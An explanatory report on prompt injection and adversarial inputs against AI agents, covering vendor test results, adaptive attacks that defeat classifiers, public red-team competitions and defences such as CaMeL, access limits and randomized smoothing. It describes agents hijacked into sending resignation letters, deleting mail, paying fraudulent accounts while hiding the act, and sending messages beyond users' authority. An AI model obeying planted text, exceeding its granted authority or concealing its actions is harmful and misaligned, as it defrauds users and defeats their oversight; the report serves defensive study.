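David C says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, though he doesn't claim to have proved this. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

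### The case that the problem is permanent

David C's argument rests on how today's models work, so it might not apply to a new design. The argument in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) would apply to other designs too.

Prompt injection is hard to rule out partly because a useful agent has to read untrusted text. An agent that pays bills, for example, has to open invoices. Accepting invoices only from known suppliers would help, but a criminal could send one from a supplier's hacked email account.

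The agent must also let some of this text affect what it does. An invoice has to determine how much the firm pays and when, so an agent that ignored its contents would be safe but useless. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement may be false, but an agent that disregards all such statements will also disregard the true ones.

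Finally, whether the text *should* affect the agent's actions depends on context, which the agent may misjudge. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, originally a theory of privacy, judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions for sharing it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same criteria to an agent's actions. Suppose the firm receives an email saying that Marlow Print has changed banks, with a new account number. The agent should change the ledger if Marlow Print sent the email and the firm lets suppliers update their details that way, but not if a fraudster sent the same words.

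They support this with a simple proof. If a genuine email and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent, and it has no way to check them, it must accept both with the same probability, *p*. It then wrongly rejects the genuine email with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that accepts only 1% of these frauds must therefore reject 99% of the genuine emails that look the same.

More evidence would remove the difficulty, and a clerk could get it by phoning Marlow Print on a number the firm already had. But if each call costs $8, as much as the clerk's check of an account number, the calls save more than they cost only when more than one such email in 1,000 is fraudulent. The firm might not know that fraud had become that common until after a loss.

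Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show such identical pairs will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. They also don't think defences are futile. But they argue that attackers can keep inventing new situations while each check covers only some of them, so a fully autonomous agent will always have to choose between obeying too much and refusing too much.

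The proof is convincing, but it would apply equally to a human clerk, because nobody can tell a perfect forgery from the real thing without further evidence. The proof therefore shows that perfect prevention is too much to expect of anyone who can't check every claim, but it doesn't show how an agent compares with a person.

In the paper's experiments, agents made mistakes that a careful assistant would probably avoid. In 300 scenarios, an agent received a request that went beyond the limited authority its user had given it. With no earlier requests to learn from, three models carried out 30% to 36% of these requests. After they had seen some proper requests, the rates fell to between 7% and about 25%. In another 100 scenarios, an email thread combined a request that the user had authorized with one that they had not. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorized message 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and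 Claude Sonnet 4.6 6%.

Neither experiment involved an attacker. When the user said that outside messages needed their approval, the two better models stopped sending unauthorized ones, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. The firm could also tell its agent that every new account number needs the owner's approval. That would prevent some of the agent's own misjudgements, but it might not stop a determined attacker. In a separate test, an automated attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios when it could revise its emails after each failure, compared with under 1% for unrevised emails.

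Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that two programs designed to detect injections did little better than chance, or worse, at picking out emails that falsely claimed the user's authorization. This counts less against the programs than it might seem to, because they saw only the emails, and nobody could tell from those alone what the user had authorized.

### OpenAI's comparison with scams

OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own products. In October 2025 its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem", as Willison (2025) reports in *Prompt injection*. That December, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security rules) and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

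The post was about Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a model to find attacks on this agent by trying them in simulation and learning from the results. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI used the attacks the model found to train a more resistant version of the agent. It says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, and eventually to make the agent as trustworthy as a "highly competent, security-aware colleague".

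The comparison with scams is apt because scams and prompt injection both exploit a failure of judgement, and most people keep using email although they know some of it is fraudulent. But Willison objects that a colleague who betrays someone's trust faces social consequences, while an AI system can't be held accountable. He also sees an advantage for OpenAI, which can watch for new attacks across all its users and respond centrally, faster than any employer could retrain its whole staff, so a successful trick may not work for long.

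In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, told a security conference that prompt injection was still an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Low rates and restricted agents

Successful prompt injections may be rare even though nobody can fully prevent them. In 2026, members of the public sent one AI assistant about 6,000 emails trying to get a secret out of it, and none worked. None of 720 attacks succeeded in an Anthropic-commissioned test of Claude's coding agent. Willison found such results encouraging but advised against relying on them where an attack could do irreversible damage. He has long argued that a fix that works 99% of the time isn't good enough in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

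Whether attackers try this depends partly on what each attempt costs them. If one malicious invoice in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $8,000, the average return is 80 cents per invoice. An email costs much less than that to send, so the attack would still be profitable. It might not be if failed attempts got the attacker caught or blocked. David C recommends keeping detailed logs partly because attackers usually have to refine their methods, and their early failures can reveal them.

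Restricting what an agent can do gives firmer assurance because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For example, if a payment tool can pay only accounts in a ledger that the agent can't edit, untrusted text in an invoice can still affect the amount paid but can't send money to an account outside the ledger. This restriction holds even if prompt injection can never be fully prevented.

This is less convenient for the firm, because a person has to add new suppliers and update bank details. The guarantee also doesn't cover dishonest suppliers already in the ledger, who could still use hidden text to get a bill paid twice. Similarly, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, but injected text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong.

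Researchers at Meta have proposed a rule of thumb that, without supervision by a person or some other reliable check, an agent should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted material, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate with outsiders. The firm's agent has all three, so under this rule someone should approve its payments.

Restrictions also have to cover what the agent can reach indirectly. The agent that sorted Cline's problem reports could not access the credentials for publishing new versions, but it shared stored files with another automated process that could. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with those files and wait for the other process to use them.

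## How well defences against prompt injection work

Developers defend agents against prompt injection in four main ways. They train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, add classifiers that screen documents and proposed actions, design the agent so that untrusted text can't determine its actions, and limit what the agent can access. Training and screening make successful attacks rarer, and the best recent products stop almost every attack in their makers' tests. The last two methods can completely prevent a particular bad payment, but they usually make the agent less useful.

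### Training and screening

Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results as it practises a task. The model works through simulated web pages that contain attacks and earns a reward when it identifies a hidden instruction and does not follow it, even if the instruction sounds official or urgent. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company collects attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic adds any attack that succeeds against a current model to the library it uses to train later models.

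OpenAI does something similar with the automated attacker that found the resignation-letter attack. The attacker can see the target agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and it has learned to steer an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps. Training an agent against such attacks makes it less likely to obey them but can't guarantee that it won't. OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

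A classifier is a model that sorts material into categories, such as safe and suspicious. Anthropic's browser agent uses classifiers at two points. Classifiers called probes scan the result of each tool call, such as the text of an email. When a probe detects a likely attack, the agent receives a warning to treat the text with suspicion. Another classifier compares each action the agent is about to take with the user's original request, and blocks it if the two don't match.

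In the invoice example, this second check would probably stop the agent from emailing the firm's customer list to a stranger, because nobody asked for that. It might not stop a payment to the wrong account. The owner asked the agent to pay Marlow Print $8,000, so a payment of $8,000 marked "Marlow Print" looks right even if the account belongs to someone else.

Multiplying the failure rates of two layers gives their combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. If the model obeys 4% of attacks and the classifier misses 5%, independent failures would let 0.2% of attacks through. The real figure could be higher, because a message that reads like routine business correspondence might fool both.

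### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked excellent when their inventors tested them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 of these defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

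Their automated attacks all propose some text, measure how close it came to succeeding, and use the result to write a better version. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

Attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Two defences emphasize the user's request by marking trusted text or repeating the request after the untrusted text. They let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

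Classifiers did little better, and adding more of them didn't solve the problem. The attack beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless documents.

These figures come from long searches for an attack that works, so they aren't comparable with the success rate of a single malicious invoice. The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computing that took. When they attacked the detectors, they also gave the attacking program each detector's confidence score, which a criminal emailing invoices to a firm would not see.

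The results also don't settle how well vendors' current training works. Nasr and colleagues note that training against a fixed set of attacks failed in image recognition too, while generating new attacks during training gave meaningful protection against attacks of that type. OpenAI's method is closer to the second approach because it uses an attacker that keeps learning. But the study does show that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be the only kind a small firm faces.

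People are still better than programs at getting past defences against prompt injection. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded every time.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

With training and screening, one model still both reads the invoice and decides what to do. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates these jobs. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay Marlow Print's latest invoice. One model sees this request but never sees the invoice. It writes a short program to open the invoice, extract the amount, look up Marlow Print's account in the ledger, and make the payment.

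A second model reads the invoice and extracts the amount, but it has no tools and can't add a step. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool call. For example, the firm could require every account number in a payment to come from the ledger.

Text hidden in the invoice could still change the amount but couldn't redirect the payment, as with a payment tool restricted to the ledger. This protection resembles parameterized queries, which prevent SQL injection. It depends on correct software and sensible rules, but not on a model's ability to recognize an attack.

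The basic idea of separating reading from acting is much older than language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 1976 article on secure information flow alongside CaMeL and two more recent proposals, FIDES and Progent. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested uses this kind of separation, so their results don't show how well such a design would work.

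The main drawback is less flexibility, because the first model has to plan the work before anyone has read the invoice. That works for paying a bill, but less well for a request such as "deal with this morning's emails", where the right next step depends on what the emails say. If Marlow Print emails an offer to reprint the brochures for half the price, the agent would need a plan that already covered such an offer, or a person to decide.

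*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, finds that most can't support what it calls "context-dependent" work. Some can, but only with a person's help. It also finds that 33 of the 41 works it covers require extra computing, and 18 of those rely heavily on an additional language model. An agent confined to predictable tasks may still be useful, since much of a firm's bookkeeping is predictable. But a conventional payment program that uses a model only to read the invoices might do that work nearly as well.

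### Limits on access

A simpler defence is to give the agent access only to what it needs. An agent that isn't signed in to the bank can't pay anyone through the bank's website, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so. OpenAI recommends using the Atlas agent in logged-out mode unless a task requires an account, or limiting it to the sites it needs.

Anthropic suggests giving its browser agent a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Administrators can restrict the agent to approved sites. Users can also have 1Password, a password manager, fill in logins so that the agent never sees the password and can't be tricked into revealing it. An attacker might still get the agent to misuse the account once it has signed in.

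Limiting what an agent can access doesn't protect it from malicious instructions in the places it can still reach. If the firm restricts its agent to the bank and the accounting software, nobody can lure the agent to an unfamiliar website, but an invoice stored in the accounting software could still contain instructions to misuse the bank account. Lists of forbidden sites are weaker than lists of approved ones, because someone has to think of every dangerous site in advance. Anthropic says it has probably missed some sites in the categories it blocks.

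Anthropic has relaxed some limits as its agent has become more resistant to prompt injection. In August 2025 Anthropic blocked the agent from financial sites, but the current version can open them with the user's permission. Actions that a classifier rates as safe now go ahead by default, whereas previously the user had to approve them. These changes make the agent more useful, but a successful attack could do more damage, so risk falls by less than the attack success rate does.

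### One browser agent over a year

Anthropic has published test results for its browser agent since the first trial, so readers can follow one product over time. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) announced a trial with 1,000 users that August. In 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email disguised as one from the user's employer led the agent to delete the user's messages. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

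Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted it would ever be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. Anthropic tested the agent in its autonomous mode, which the company didn't recommend to users at the time.

In November 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest model, against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic said that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk".

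By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. Anthropic retired the test because it could no longer show whether one model was better than another or whether a new safeguard helped. The replacement test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who are paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

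| Date | Model | Test | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not named | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 browser environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with November 2025 safeguards |
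| August 2026 | Opus 5 | Same | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Same | Not given | 0% |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | Same | Not given | 0.3% |

According to the news site VentureBeat, the May 2026 figures come from the system card for Opus 4.8, the vendor's report on the new model's abilities and risks.

The rates in the table probably rose between November and May because the attacks became stronger, not because the agent became more vulnerable. Opus 4.5 appears twice, with what seem to be the same safeguards, and its attack success rate rose from 1.4% to 16.7%. The safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked in the first test, but only about one in 20 in the second.

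Other changes may have contributed. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 without extended thinking (lengthy reasoning before the model acts) in November and with it in August. This can matter, because Opus 4.8's rate with safeguards was 0.5% with thinking and zero without. Anthropic also replaced the model that judged whether attacks had succeeded. The new method gives fewer false positives, which should lower the measured rate if it has any effect.

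The newer rates also count only attacks that reached the model. Sometimes the agent never opens the page with the hidden text, so the chance that a planted attack works is lower than the published rate.

The most informative comparison is between models in the August 2026 test, because they faced the same attacks. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.5, which suggests real progress in training. With current safeguards, the success rate fell to zero, or to 0.3% for Fable 5, and Anthropic says that every successful attack involved a low-severity scenario. These are the best results for any version of the agent, but Anthropic knew about the attacks and could prepare for them. The November safeguards also performed well at first, then did worse against harder attacks written later.

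### Public competitions

Outsiders have tested agents too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, so it wasn't entirely independent of the firms whose models it tested.

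The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply, so a victim might never look at the log. In the invoice example, the agent would send the money to the attacker and then report that it had paid Marlow Print.

Attacks succeeded against every model. Across all attempts, including experiments by beginners, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%).

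Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. An attacker who could exchange several messages might succeed more often.

The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. The researchers also took the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on the strongest ones. One attack template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models.

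Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist prompt injection isn't enough, and they recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but those models lacked the vendors' latest safeguards.

Newer competitions come closer to testing real products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes further rounds of the Gray Swan competition through August 2026. These rounds included attempts to steal private data, destroy files and cause unintended payments. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, which include the software around the model. That contest should show better how well a vendor's full set of defences holds up against attackers it didn't choose.

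### Results for newer models

OpenAI's figures show why buyers should check which kind of attack a vendor tested. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update to the system card reported a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. For indirect attacks, the average was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A vendor that advertised only the direct-attack rate would mislead a firm whose agent reads invoices from strangers, because an attack hidden in an invoice is indirect. The earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and reported a robustness score instead of an attack success rate.

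Anthropic's recent models have mostly improved, but not on every measure. The company's June 2026 system card reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. It says Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and finds comparable setbacks in the documents for GPT-5.5. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model can do better on one test and worse on another.

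Opus 5, released in July, did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

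Google's models have also become more resistant in outside tests. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in that comparison, at 2.5%. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these results may understate how well its current models resist attacks.

### What a low rate means

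If attempts are independent and each has a 0.3% chance of success, the rate against Fable 5, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.997ⁿ. That is about 3% for 10 attempts, 26% for 100 and 95% for 1,000. At the 11.2% rate of August 2025, the chance for 10 attempts was about 70%.

A small firm that receives a handful of malicious invoices a year would therefore be fairly safe at a 0.3% attack success rate, at least against attacks like those in the test. But if a vendor had a million customers and each customer's agent met one such attack a year, about 3,000 would succeed.

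Real attack attempts aren't independent, and tests with repeated attempts suggest how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test of very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 for an agent operating a computer through its screen without safeguards.

| Model | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
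|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | – | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | – | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

With safeguards, the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. The formula is fairly accurate for 10 attempts but greatly overstates the risk after 100, probably because successful attacks cluster in some scenarios, just as ordinary errors cluster in some tasks. Repeated attempts add little risk in a scenario where attacks almost never work.

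Dependence between attacks can also harm users when an attacker sends the same text to many of them. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent, each receives one malicious invoice, and each attack has a 0.3% chance of succeeding. The expected number of losses is three, and if the attacks are unrelated, the actual number will usually be close to that. If all the firms receive the same text and their agents respond identically, there is a 0.3% chance that every firm suffers a loss, and otherwise none does.

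In the Gray Swan competition, even a successful attack often failed when the researchers repeated it on the same model. Vendors may also block an attack once they learn of it. But an attacker who gets an agent to hide what it did may delay that discovery, perhaps long enough to use the attack on many more firms.

### What a result of zero means

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

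Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding test, but the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 1.5%. Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, but up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The upper limit is about 0.4% for Claude's coding agent, which resisted 720 attacks, and 0.05% for another AI assistant, which resisted 6,000 attack emails. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row.

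By the same reasoning, the difference between Fable 5's 0.3% and Mythos 5's 0% may be luck unless the test was large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. If both had a true rate of 0.3%, there would be about a 41% chance of seeing no successes against Mythos in 300 attacks, and about a 5% chance in 1,000.

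All these limits assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test. More attempts give a tighter limit, but even a very large test may reveal little if attackers switch to a new method. Before Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, Meta SecAlign had a measured rate of 2%, and a thousand more attacks of the old kind would only have confirmed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of a model's general behaviour, cautioning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

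Limits on what an agent can do need a different kind of test. If the payment tool accepts only account numbers from the ledger, a tester can try to pay an account that isn't in the ledger, and a programmer can inspect the rule that blocks the payment. The programmer doesn't have to guess what the next malicious invoice will contain. The firm would still have to check that no other tool lets the agent edit the ledger.

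## Adversarial inputs: material made to be misread

An agent can ignore every hidden instruction in an invoice and still pay the wrong account because it misreads the number. In research, an adversarial input is one that somebody has changed so that a model misperceives it but a person does not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a panda that looks the same to a person after a small, calculated change, but that the model no longer recognizes as a panda.

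The change can be visible. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who misled face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Few people who saw the frames or stickers would have thought they mattered.

### Two meanings of the term

In policies and warnings, "adversarial input" can mean any hostile content, including hidden instructions. Even technical documents mix this broad sense with the narrower one, input altered so that a model misreads it. Vassilev and colleagues classify altered inputs and indirect prompt injection as different attacks, but they also use "adversarial input" in their introduction for attempts to make a model reveal hidden information.

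Suppose an attacker alters the scan of Marlow Print's invoice so that the agent reads an 8 in the account number as a 3. The scan contains no instruction, so this is an adversarial input in the research sense, not prompt injection. If the scan instead contains an instruction in tiny print to pay another account, and the agent obeys it, that is prompt injection. The agent read the instruction correctly, so it is an adversarial input only in the loose sense.

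A person can usually tell these cases apart by enlarging the image and looking for an instruction. That doesn't work for the attack in *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which put an image patch with no readable text on web pages. Some agents that saw the patch ran commands their users had not asked for. This attack fits the research sense of "adversarial input" better, because the model responds to something a person can't see. Software that searches pages for suspicious text would not detect the patch.

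### A history of broken defences

Researchers were already fooling spam filters with adversarial inputs in 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. An attacker might therefore be able to use their own model to prepare an image that fools someone else's.

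*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial inputs fool neural networks mainly because the networks behave too much like simple sums. Earlier researchers had attributed the problem to the networks' complexity. An image consists of many thousands of colour values. If a model roughly adds up a contribution from each, slightly changing every value in the most harmful direction can change the total a lot, even if no single change is noticeable. The paper also proposed *adversarial training*, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data.

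Many other defences followed, but most failed under stronger tests, as defences against prompt injection later did. Vassilev and colleagues report that two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and that another team defeated 13 defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a standard set of attacks on more than 50 defended models showed that the reported robustness of most was more than ten percentage points too high.

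Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification more promising. Randomized smoothing can guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the answer. Formal verification proves mathematically how a network will behave, but it still requires too much computation for large models.

### Where the benchmarks stand

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies the same attacks to every model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary models without adversarial training. The table shows the most robust model on each of three image sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000.

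| Image set | Largest change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Accuracy under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The figures for accuracy under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack might fool the models more often. They also cover only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may not show what current methods could achieve.

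Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 percentage points less accurate on them than the best ordinary model. Even if the ordinary model failed on every attacked image, attackers would have to alter more than about 16% of all images before the robust model made fewer mistakes overall. Below that share, the robust model could still be worth using if a successful attack did far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

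Some of this gap reflects differences in design. Across all 30 ImageNet models, the average loss was about 18 points compared with the best ordinary model, but 8.5 points compared with one of the same or a similar design.

### A guarantee against small changes

A leaderboard shows that known attacks failed, whereas *certified robustness* is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for a method that works with any image classifier. The method adds different random noise to many copies of an image, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label.

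The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top label has a probability of at least *p* under this noise, and *p* is above one half, the answer can't change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius *R* is about 0.64.

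The proof works because moving the image by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If *d* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so each label's probability can't change much. In the worst case, the top label's probability falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). That is still above one half when *d* is less than *R*, so the top label remains the most common.

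*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a more general formula that also uses the probability of the second most likely label. If the top label has a probability of 90% and the second has 5%, the radius rises from 0.64 to about 0.73.

These distances are small. The distance *d* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of about 1.73, which is well outside the guarantee. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over an image with 150,000 colour values changes each value by less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

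More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes but makes the image harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of images against changes smaller than 0.5. For the rest, the classifier was wrong or its answer wasn't guaranteed against changes up to that size.

The software can only estimate *p* from the copies it tests. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that the guarantee therefore holds with a chosen level of confidence, and that the procedure may return no answer. If 100 copies all receive the same label, *p* is at least about 97% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.94 at σ = 0.5. Testing 1,000 copies with the same result would raise the radius only to about 1.37.

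The guarantee also doesn't mean the answer is correct. A classifier that mistakes a clean 8 for a 3 may be guaranteed to keep making the same mistake.

### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to agents

Randomized smoothing takes a vote among a fixed set of labels. An agent given 100 noisy copies of an invoice might write 100 different sentences, with no majority. A programmer could take a vote on one item, such as the account number, but the result would guarantee nothing about the agent's other decisions.

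It is also difficult to measure how much a change to text matters. Small changes to a colour value usually leave a picture's meaning intact, but removing "not" from "do not pay" reverses the instruction, and a distance that counted changed words would treat that change as tiny. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have adapted smoothing to regions of other shapes, but have also found limits to the method. Even a good measure of distance would not help against an attacker who can write a whole web page or replace a whole picture.

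Agents also take many steps, and each screen may depend on their earlier actions, so a guarantee for the first screenshot doesn't cover the next one. If each of 100 screenshots had its own guarantee at 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one guarantee was false could be nearly 10%. With 100 noisy copies of each screenshot, the agent would also have to run its model 10,000 times for one task.

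### Agents that work from images and screens

Without such a guarantee, developers have to rely on tests. A 2025 attack by Wu and colleagues altered less than 5% of a web page's pixels and succeeded 67% of the time, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Having agents reflect on their choices or explore several options sometimes made the attack more successful.

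Han, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the same attack to their own tests in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. They counted it as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. By that measure, it succeeded 9% to 16% of the time, depending on the agent. The other test conditions differed too, so the lower rate doesn't show that agents had become safer.

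Their own attack worked much better. It targeted agents that view a screenshot and choose from a list of items on the page. The attacker controlled only one picture on the page, such as a product photo or a profile picture. The researchers prepared each picture with full access to an open model, then tested the attack on 2,250 tasks in which the agent would otherwise have chosen a different item. The tasks covered 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and a simulated shop. The researchers substituted the altered pictures only in their own browser, so no real customers saw them.

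On average, the agent chose the attacker's item 91.9% of the time. When tests of one agent continued to the end of the task, it completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of cases. The attack was less successful on a home-services site, where the pictures were often smaller.

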